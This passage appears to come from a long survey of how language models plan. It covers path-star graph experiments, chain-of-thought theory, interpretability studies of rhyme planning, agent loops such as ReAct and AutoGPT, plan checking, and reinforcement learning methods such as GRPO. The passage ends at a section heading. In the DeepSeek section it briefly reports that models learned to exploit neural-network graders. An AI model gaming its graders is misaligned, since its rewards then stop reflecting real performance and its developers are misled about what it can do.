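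They could make the task easy by reversing the answer. The model then writes 8, 1, 7, 5, and each token takes one look-up. They also tried "teacherless" training, which hides the correct earlier tokens and makes the model predict the whole path from the graph. This worked in only five of 15 reported experiments, according to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024). When it worked, the models tended to learn the later nodes first, as expected if they were working backward from the goal.

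Frydenlund also trained models to predict only the first node, where the look-up could not help, and they still failed. The look-up therefore does harm mainly by using up training signals that could have taught the network to trace the arm in stages.

A year later, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got networks to learn the task with ordinary next-token training. One method randomly hides some of the earlier tokens. If 7 is hidden, for example, the network can find 1 by tracing back one step from 8, and tracing back is part of what it must do to find the first node. Success became less frequent as the arms grew longer or more numerous. Still, these results contradict the broad claim that next-token prediction can't teach this kind of planning, though success depends heavily on the exact form of the task.

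Other researchers changed the training objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports perfect accuracy on a graph with five arms of length five, where a model that predicted several future tokens at once failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state and reports almost 100% accuracy on every path-star graph it tested. Where the graph is stored also matters. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), the network had memorised one fixed graph in its weights, and it learned to find paths that it hadn't seen in training.

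Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but didn't test, that ordinary text can cause the same problem. A novelist may choose a backstory before choosing the conflict it will later resolve, but a model trained on the finished novel always sees the conflict first. But real text also contains easier problems, which the path-star task was designed to exclude, and these may teach some of the intermediate steps.

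### More steps by writing more tokens

A transformer's fixed number of layers also limits how many dependent steps it can do for each token. This wasn't the obstacle on the path-star graph, because the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the arm's length. One layer can find the node two steps back, the next can combine two of those jumps to reach four steps back, and so on. An arm of 16 nodes takes about four doublings.

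Some problems don't seem to have this kind of shortcut. Suppose a long list of instructions rearranges five books on a shelf. Complexity theorists believe that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can work out the final order for lists of every length, although nobody has proved it. But the task is easy for a model that writes down the order after each instruction, because each line depends only on the previous line and one instruction.

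The text a language model writes for itself before it answers is called a chain of thought. It gives the model more serial computation because each new token can depend on the last. A model with 50 layers can do at most 50 layers' worth of dependent steps for one token, but up to 50,000 over a chain of 1,000 tokens. However, results from the upper layers can reach the lower layers of later tokens only through the words the model writes, which carry limited information.

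Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much these extra steps add. They add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but a number proportional to the length is enough for problems such as the bookshelf. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result for a polynomial number of steps, such as the square or cube of the length. With that many, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

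The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Networks trained on the path-star task failed at it even though it was well within their theoretical abilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the two results are compatible, because their models had to choose the first node before writing anything else. If the training answers had included the backward path first, the models would have had a chain of thought to learn from.

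Language models had already learned from text to use some intermediate steps. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues raised the accuracy of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, from 17.9% to 56.9% on grade-school mathematics problems by adding a few worked examples to the prompt, without further training.

### Choosing the rhyme first

A model that uses a chain of thought writes down at least some of its plan. In a 2025 study published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company looked for plans that a model doesn't write down. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

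To check whether the model improvised most of the second line and looked for a rhyme only at the end, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal computations using "features". Most features are inactive at any moment, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. At the line break before the second line, features for words that rhyme with "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons.

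When Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they suppressed the rhyming feature, it ended with "jaguar", according to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. They also inserted the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. It often rewrote the rest of the line to lead up to that word. In the example they examined, the edits affected the rhyme only when made at the line break.

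Like the edits to the Sokoban network, these edits are much better evidence of internal planning than a decoder alone. The model represented a word several tokens ahead and used it to choose the words in between. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and the plans covered just one line of verse. In the other poems, their tools may have missed the features, or the model may have improvised.

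Outsiders could not easily check the result because Claude's weights are not public and the method is expensive, so several groups ran simpler tests on open models in 2026.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word ("forward planning") and to choose earlier words that lead up to it ("backward planning"). For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a".

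In tests of five sizes of Qwen3, an open family of models, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". The larger models had features for the planned noun, and strengthening these features made "an" more likely even in mid-sized models that usually got it wrong.

Couplets gave a weaker result. Editing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the two largest models produce a new rhyme about 40% of the time, while their rhyming accuracy without edits was around 60%. However, the words the models wrote before the new rhyme didn't make it easier to reach. The models seemed to take the rhyming sound from the first line once they were near the end of the second.

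Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, directly compared decoding a model's internal activity with editing it. In the largest model from each of three families, a decoder could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, even though the rhyme could be decoded at the line break. Replacing the activity at the last word of the first line did have an effect in those two models.

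Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models in *What's the plan?* and describe implicit planning as universal, even in models with one billion parameters. For each model, they picked the place where editing the internal activity changed the later rhyme most, which could be either the line break or the last word of the first line. Editing that last word may only change the information the model later retrieves from it, so the effect is weak evidence of a plan.

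Maar and colleagues also have evidence of backward planning that this objection doesn't cover. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had each model complete the line again. The models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words had made it more likely. Hanna and Ameisen's edited lines didn't show this effect. Until researchers run both tests on the same models and couplets, it's hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

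Foresight within a chain of thought also appears to be short. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), a decoder's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. Accuracy then fell, except in tasks with very regular reasoning. By contrast, the probe on the Sokoban network could read moves 50 steps ahead. A language model may have less need to plan that far ahead when it can write down one step, read it back and continue.

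Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing also reduces the pressure to plan. If a model predicts "a" because it hasn't anticipated "accountant", training supplies the correct "an" anyway, and the model can then easily predict the noun. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the model would have to continue from its mistake.

### Loops written around the model

While these questions about foresight were open, programmers wrote loops that let language models act. Researchers call the software around a model, which supplies tools, memory, prompts and control flow, a scaffold. One of the most influential was ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its loop is simple:

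```
repeat:
    show the model the task and everything so far
    let it write a thought and an action
    carry out the action
    add the result to the record
until the action is "finish"
```

If asked where a book's author was born, the model might first write that it needs to identify the author. It might then search for the book, read the result, and search for the author's name. A program runs the searches, but the model decides what to search for and when to stop. The prompt contains a few records of people solving similar tasks in this format, so the model is still predicting how such a record would continue.

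Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with PaLM on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. It got 27.4% right, slightly fewer than the 29.4% for a chain of thought without searches. It did better on tasks with longer sequences of actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for the best prompt without written thoughts and 37% for an agent trained to imitate experts. On a simulated shopping site, adding written thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40%.

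The searches reduced invented facts, which caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures that the researchers examined in the Wikipedia task but none of ReAct's. ReAct's characteristic problem was that it sometimes repeated the same thought and action over and over, and nothing in the loop required it to try something else.

Yao and another group of colleagues put a tree search around the model in 2023, in *Tree of Thoughts*. Their main example was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. Starting with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search can go like this:

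1. The model proposes several first equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. The model rates each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program keeps the best five.
3. The model proposes second equations from each of these, such as 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. The program again keeps the best five.
4. The model finds 4 × 6 = 24.

With GPT-4, this search solved 74% of 100 hard puzzles, while a single chain of thought solved 4%. About 60% of the chains went wrong at the first equation. In a single chain, as on the path-star graph, the model had to commit to a first step whose value depended on later ones, whereas the scaffold let it evaluate the consequences before choosing.

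A fairer comparison allows the chain of thought more computation. With 100 attempts at each puzzle, and one correct answer counted as success, it solved 49% of the puzzles at about two-thirds of the cost of the tree search. The tree search solved 45% when it kept only the best candidate at each step. Much of its gain therefore came from breaking the puzzle into steps and judging each one, and the rest came from searching more widely.

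The division of labour resembles AlphaZero's, except that nobody trained the network on the results of the search. *PlanU* (2025) reports that Tree of Thoughts also beat a single chain of thought on block-stacking problems with three smaller models. RAP, which uses the language model as a world model inside a Monte Carlo tree search, did even better. Reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to use long chains of thought, later did some of this exploring and backtracking in their own text.

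ReAct and Tree of Thoughts worked on tasks with a clear end. In spring 2023, two popular open-source projects attempted tasks without one. AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, took a few goals in plain English. On each cycle, GPT-4 received the goals and a record of recent events, wrote a plan and a criticism of it, and chose a command, such as searching the web or writing a file. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, kept a task list and used three separate prompts to carry out the first task, add new tasks based on the result, and sort the list by priority.

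These programs kept their goals in a simple sense, because the code inserted the original goal into every prompt, but this didn't make them good at long tasks. Users found that they repeated searches, lost track of finished work, and spent a lot of money on side tasks. The standard version of GPT-4 had a context of about 8,000 tokens, so the scaffold had to drop or summarise most of a long record. BabyAGI's design could also make its task list grow indefinitely. If each completed task adds an average of 1.5 new ones, the list is 50 tasks longer after 100 completed tasks.

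Grégoire Mialon and colleagues measured the drop in performance in late 2023 with GAIA, a set of practical questions that require tools such as web search:

| GAIA level | Typical steps | People | GPT-4 alone | AutoGPT with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | 93.9% | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 2 | 5 to 10 | 91.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 3 | More than 10 | 87.3% | 0% | 0% |

AutoGPT's loop helped a little on the shortest questions and did worse than GPT-4 alone on the medium-length ones. AutoGPT relied on GPT-4 to judge its own progress, so one wrong judgment could affect every later step, whereas STRIPS could test precisely whether its goal was true and whether each step had worked. Later coding agents kept loops much like ReAct's but used stronger models and got feedback from running the code.

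### A separate program to check the plan

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati attributes language models' apparent planning to approximate retrieval of plans they have seen. He regards the models as good sources of ideas, but argues that those ideas need an external check and that models shouldn't judge their own plans.

Much of the early evidence came from PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its best-known problems use Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. The prompt gives each action's preconditions and effects, as in STRIPS. GPT-4 solved about 35% of 600 problems, although they had at most five blocks. In a version that renamed the actions with unrelated words, GPT-4 solved 4% at best. The new names don't affect a classical planner,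 so Kambhampati's group took the drop as a sign that GPT-4 was relying on familiar wording.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Kambhampati and colleagues, proposes a loop in which the model suggests a plan and an external program tests it. If an action's preconditions don't hold, the program reports the problem and the model tries again. Finding a plan may require a huge search, but checking one takes only a single pass through its steps. Any plan that passes is correct according to the written description of the domain.

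In a 2023 experiment by Valmeekam, Kambhampati and a colleague, GPT-4 solved 40% of 100 Blocksworld problems on its first attempt. The figure rose to 55% when GPT-4 also criticised the plans and had them revised, and to 88% when an established plan-checking program called VAL did the criticising instead. GPT-4 had accepted many invalid plans, so most of the benefit depended on an accurate check.

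An external checker has the same weakness as STRIPS. If the domain description leaves out the cup on top of the box, VAL will approve a plan that breaks the cup. A checker also can't come up with good plans. In another of the group's experiments, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems with disguised names, even with repeated feedback from VAL.

Language models can now find some plans by themselves, despite earlier claims that they can't. In September 2024, Valmeekam's group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the original Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only 24% of larger problems that required at least 20 steps.

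Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems and later added models from 2026. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and they also include Sokoban and six other domains. The planners had 30 minutes per task, and the language models had no tools. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360:

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
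|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results fell only slightly when random names replaced the ordinary ones, which is hard to explain if it relied on familiar wording alone. Its chains of thought show that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so memory may have helped there. But in the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with ordinary names. Its performance was still uneven. It solved 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Corrêa and colleagues also note that the planners use far less computation.

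These results weaken Kambhampati's argument about finding plans more than his argument for verifying them. Language models can still produce invalid plans, and Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with the validator VAL before counting it.

Success on long Blocksworld problems may also require less search than it seems. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, point out that a set of towers is a path-star graph, with the table at the centre and each tower as an arm. To move a block into place, the model has to work out from a shuffled list of facts which tower contains it, then remove everything above it. In their main tests, each tower contains at most one block that the goal requires. A short procedure could always find the shortest plan for these problems without comparing alternatives.

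The paper's detailed results are less impressive than its abstract, which describes language models as following the theoretical optimum with near-perfect precision. In a test with a growing number of required blocks, Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58% of the problems and found the shortest plan for 21%. When each tower contained two required blocks, so that the order of moves mattered more, it solved about the same share but found the shortest plan for only 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues think it had learned a good strategy for the simpler towers and fell back on a less efficient one for the others.

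A chain of thought lets these models carry out very long plans, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729 steps, but much of the work may be applying a known procedure and tracking the state. GPT-5 solved 205 of the tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, while GPT-4.1 solved only 20, even though it could also write a chain of thought. The researchers think the difference probably comes from GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning.

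## Training through the whole chain of reasoning and action, 2024 to 2026

Reasoning models such as o1-preview and GPT-5 have a different training objective from plain text predictors. Developers let the model write its own chain of thought, check the final answer, and use gradient descent to make chains that end in correct answers more likely. The quantity to raise is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,r(x, y)\,\right]$$

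where $x$ is a problem from the training set $D$, $y$ is everything the model writes in response under its policy $\pi_\theta$, and $r$ is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

On the path-star graph, this would remove the shortcut that teacher forcing allowed, because the model would no longer be given the correct earlier tokens. If the model happened to trace the path backward from the goal before answering, it would answer correctly, and training would make it more likely to work backward next time.

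### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1. The best-documented early case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a text predictor with 671 billion weights, and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. For accuracy, a program compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. For format, the model had to put its reasoning between two markers and its answer between two others. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. The researchers decided against using a second neural network to grade reasoning problems, because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders during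 large-scale training.

Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The chains of thought also grew steadily longer, although training didn't reward length.

The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. In one example, it squared both sides of an equation twice, reached an awkward fourth-degree polynomial, wrote "Wait, wait", and went back to the original equation. The word "wait" suddenly became more common at one point in training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by outside researchers, treats "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs that the model is reconsidering what it wrote.

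In STRIPS, programmers wrote the code that detected a failed step and made a new plan. DeepSeek's researchers wrote no such code, but their reward could still favour backtracking, because a chain that corrects an error earns the full reward, while one that carries on with the error earns nothing for accuracy.

It's harder to tell how much the extra length helped. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and average length jumped. The old limit had probably been cutting some chains short. But length alone doesn't seem to be enough to raise accuracy. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), researchers gave small models that answer questions about images a direct reward for longer responses. The responses grew much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same.

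The backtracking may also have come partly from the base model's training data. DeepSeek-V3-Base had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model had therefore seen a great deal of written reasoning and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

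R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the main release, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first trained the model on thousands of examples of more readable reasoning. It scored 59.0% on the AIME after that stage and 79.8% after further training. They also added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. Rewarding correct answers does not directly encourage readable reasoning, and making the reasoning readable can reduce accuracy somewhat.

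### The group-relative update

DeepSeek's training algorithm, called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. If the attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the "advantage" of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, or about +1.73, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433$, or about −0.58. Training makes every token in the two successful attempts more likely and every token in the other six less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The full algorithm also limits how far the policy can move in one update.

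Training reinforces a successful attempt more strongly when success is rare. If only one of the eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven succeed, each success gets only +0.38.

Unlike OpenAI Five's training, GRPO does not use a learned estimate of future return, partly because that usually requires an extra network about as large as the model itself. As a result, its credit assignment is very coarse. If a successful chain of 5,000 tokens includes 1,000 tokens spent on a dead end, those 1,000 tokens get +1.73 too. The algorithm can correct this only by averaging over many attempts, since dead ends should appear more often in the failed ones.

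A more serious difficulty arises when all the attempts get the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, and the group teaches the model nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of 8 that teach something |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
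| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

At a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups contain no success. Long tasks can easily have success rates this low. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't repair its mistakes completes a 90-step task about 1% of the time. Developers would then need groups of 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and each attempt might require running software for an hour.

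### New strategies or likelier old ones

Because the update can only reinforce what the model has already tried, it isn't obvious that this training can teach a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing trained models with their starting points, mostly base models. They used pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If its chance of solving a particular problem is $p$, then

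$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A hypothetical base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and a trained model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45% on average and the base model 2%. After 35 attempts the base model is slightly ahead, and after 256 it has solved over 99% of the problems, while the trained model remains at 50%.

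Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, in models with up to 32 billion weights. On one set of maths problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its trained version in 128 attempts. In one training run they followed closely, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On the AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems the trained model could.

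A base model might get some of these answers by luck, so the researchers read its chains of thought. It had correctly answered 25 of the hardest problems in a grade-school math set, and for 24 of them at least one chain was sound. Lucky guesses are even less likely in code, which has to pass every test. The researchers also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's chains, though they checked this on only two AIME problems.

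By contrast, when a small model learned by imitating a stronger model's chains, a method called distillation, its pass@$k$ was higher than the base model's at every $k$ tested. Imitation can therefore teach a model strategies that don't appear in its own attempts, whereas the reinforcement learning in these experiments mostly made the model more likely to use strategies it already had. It didn't do this very efficiently, since with each of six algorithms the trained model's success rate on one attempt remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's success rate over 256 attempts.

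Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in May 2025 with ProRL, short for "prolonged reinforcement learning". They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest. On some maths tasks, pass@$k$ fell at high $k$, as Yue and colleagues had found. The disagreement may therefore come partly from the choice of tasks and the length of training.

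Neither side can prove its case with pass@$k$ alone. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 97% of the time, so a strategy that looks new after training may only have been very rare before it. Yue and colleagues, on the other side, concede that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Whether a strategy counts as new therefore depends on how improbable it was before training.

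Making a model more likely to use a strategy it already has can greatly improve its performance on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten parts, and training raises the chance of solving each part from 10% to 90%. If both models had 50 attempts at each part and a way to check them, the base model would do nearly as well as the trained one. But the base model's chance of finishing the whole task in one run is 1 in 10 billion, while the trained model's is 35%. So Yue and colleagues' results, even if they apply to larger models, are compatible with a large gain on long tasks, though they count more strongly against the claim that the reward created the strategy.

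Training in stages could also help a model learn new combinations of skills. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Suppose a hard problem requires two tricks and the model uses each of them 2% of the time. It will use both in one attempt out of 2,500, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. If easier problems first teach it to use one of the tricks 90% of the time, its success rate on the hard problem rises to 1.8%, and about 13% of groups will contain a success. This is a way round Turner's blueberry problem, in which training can't reinforce a behaviour that never happens.

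### Training across many turns

R1-Zero trained on problems that each ended with a single answer. An agent with tools has to act, read the result and act again, as in ReAct, and it may get no reward until the end. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, describe this as a move from rewarding single responses to maximising the return of a whole trajectory. The update stays much the same. A program runs the loop, scores the final outcome, and adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, but not of those that came from the tools.

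Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had made little progress on training models through chains of reasoning and action by the time they released R1, which couldn't use search engines or calculators. They had also done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long.

Longer interactions also make training less stable. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO works well on short interactions, but that reward often collapses suddenly on longer ones. The paper traces part of the problem to the algorithm's use of the group average as a baseline for every action in an attempt.

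Suppose that an agent answers half of its questions correctly, so the baseline is 0.5. After a bad search, however, its chance of success is only 10%. Comparing the outcome with 0.5 from then on gives a signal of +0.5 or −0.5, whose average square is 0.25. If the baseline were 0.1, the average square would be 0.09, and with no baseline at all it would be 0.10. The group average has made the signal noisier than it would have been without any comparison. In general, Jiang and colleagues show that using a baseline $b$ instead of the best one, $b^*$, adds

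$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2\,(b - b^*)^2$$

to the variance of the update, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the action. In an experiment with web searches, the gap between the fixed baseline and the agent's actual prospects grew with the number of turns.

A learned estimate of future return, like OpenAI Five's, would adjust the baseline after each search, but it takes time to become accurate. Jiang and colleagues propose using hindsight instead. They collect the situations and actions that occurred in successful runs and compare them with those in all runs. A pretrained network first converts each situation and action into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so that two differently worded searches for the name of the American president land close together. The method then looks for a smooth scoring function $v$ that maximises

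$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{successful runs}}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all runs}}[v]$$

Because $v$ has to be smooth, actions with similar meanings get similar scores, and evidence about one wording applies to the others. The algorithm uses these scores to compute an advantage for each step and combines it with the advantage for the whole attempt. Jiang and colleagues report that this makes training considerably less noisy on several long tasks. But the scores measure which actions accompany success, and an action may accompany success only because the agent takes it when the task is nearly finished.

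### Getting the first successes

Better credit assignment can't help much if the agent never succeeds. One remedy is to start from a model already trained on examples of completed long tasks. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes how to collect such examples from the history of software projects. Programmers usually submit changes to a shared project as "pull requests", and later requests often fix or extend earlier ones. The researchers linked up to five related requests into one long task and had the language model GLM-4.6 work through them in order. The model's own code carried over from each stage to the next, so an early mistake could cause problems later.

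GLM-4.6 also compared each result with the programmers' actual change, and the researchers kept only attempts that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The 239 remaining examples averaged 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls each. The researchers then trained GLM-4.6 on these examples with ordinary next-token prediction, without reinforcement learning. Its score on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks with tools, rose 47% relative to its starting score.

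These few examples made a large difference even though the model had produced them itself, so they can't have taught it many techniques it couldn't already use. Training may instead have made it more likely to keep working the way it had in its best attempts, which would fit Yue and colleagues' account. The people who wrote the original software also helped, by breaking large projects into stages and showing what a correct result looked like.

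Designers can also make the environment more helpful. Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, did this in SciWorld, a text game in which an agent does simple science experiments, and in a set of multi-turn conversations that require software tools. During the first half of training, the environment sometimes suggested an action near the start of an attempt, such as entering the laboratory. In the second half, it sometimes gave information about the state of the task later in the attempt, such as how much of the experiment was complete. They chose this order because, in a pilot study, suggestions had helped most early and state information had helped most late.

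The researchers then tested the agents in the standard environment, without the extra help. Across two model sizes and three training algorithms, average scores were 2.82 points higher than with ordinary training. All six SciWorld scores improved, by 1.6 to 7 points. The researchers tested each model every five steps and recorded its best result, which probably overstates the results for both kinds of training.

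Some scores fell in the conversations where the user had left out necessary information, one agent's from 41% to 34%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the helpful environment had taught the agents to act on whatever cues they got instead of asking a question, a habit that would have persisted after the designers removed the help.

### Hints that disappear before the test

In *AutoScaffold*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a language model with hints in its prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much larger model, writes the hints. The paper calls them "scaffolds", though that word usually refers to the software around a model. Every ten training steps, GPT-5.5 reads some of the smaller model's attempts, identifies what is going wrong, and revises the hints. The researchers then test the smaller model without any hints.

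In one update on ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, the teacher read four failed attempts at tasks that required heating an object. Only the microwave can heat objects, but 38 of the student's actions involved the coffee machine or the stove and none involved the microwave, so the teacher rewrote the hint for heating. Other tasks required putting two objects in the same place. In 30 of 39 such games, all eight attempts had failed, often because the student placed only one object, so the teacher proposed a procedure for finding and placing the second.

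The teacher tries each new hint of this kind on tasks set aside from training, and compares how well the student does with the new hint, the old hint and no hint. For mathematics, the teacher can also show the start of the solution to a problem the student keeps failing, and show less of it once the student improves.

| Task | Student | Training without hints | AutoScaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.7% | 93.9% |
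| Questions that require searches | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| Mathematics, six tests | Qwen3-4B | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, five tests | Nemotron-1.5B | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Programs for graphics chips, correct within three tries | Qwen3-8B | 47% | 50% |

The gain on household chores is, if anything, understated, because the 93.9% is a plain average over six types of chore, and the same average for the method without hints would be about 84.6%. The gains in mathematics are small, and the scores without hints come from other researchers' papers. With Qwen3-4B, AutoScaffold did about as well as SAGE, an existing method that scored 70.0% using hint levels and a schedule designed by people. The other maths student trained for 350 steps, compared with 1,100 for a method that revealed partial solutions on a fixed schedule and scored 61.1%.

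Hints can also be too strong. If a hint gives away the answer, all eight attempts succeed, and the group teaches as little as eight failures would. Zhang and colleagues work out when a hint for a whole type of task increases the training signal, which they measure by how much rewards vary within a group. If the hint raises the success rate from $s$ to $\sigma$ on every task of that type by the same amount, the signal changes by

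$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,(\sigma - s)(1 - \sigma - s)$$

If the student completes a type of task 20% of the time, the best hint is one that raises its success rate to 50%. A hint that raises it above 80% leaves less training signal than no hint. Once the student succeeds half of the time without hints, any hint that raises its success rate further reduces the signal.

This calculation covers only how much the student can learn while it has the hint. The experiments suggest that the student can easily do worse once the hint is gone. When every attempt at a type of task included its hint, success on household chores fell to 86.0%, slightly below the rate for training without hints. Zhang and colleagues therefore use these hints in at most half of the groups, so that the student also practises without them.

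Poorly chosen hints did more damage. The success rate fell to 79.8% when training used the teacher's hints without first testing them on separate tasks, and to 78.6% when it used a fixed collection of hints from another project, both worse than ordinary training. The content of the hints and the timing of their removal matter at least as much as having hints.

AutoScaffold is also relevant to the dispute over new strategies. Its hints can turn a task with no successes into one with a few, which gives training something to reinforce. But the strategy may come from GPT-5.5 or from a written solution, so the method is partly distillation. A student that learns to look for the second object may not have discovered that strategy through reward.

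Explicit design and gradient training can therefore be combined, because designers can use explicit structure during training and then remove it. MuZero's hand-written search had already shown part of this on Atari, where it helped more in training than in play. The hints extend the idea to plain-language instructions, which another trained model can write. After training, the policy no longer needs the instruction, which makes the agent simpler to run but removes the part that people could most easily read and change. If the rules of the household game changed so that only the stove could heat food, a programmer could correct the written hint in one line, but a student that had learned the old hint might keep going to the microwave until it had more training.

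## Whether long chains hold together, 2023 to 2026

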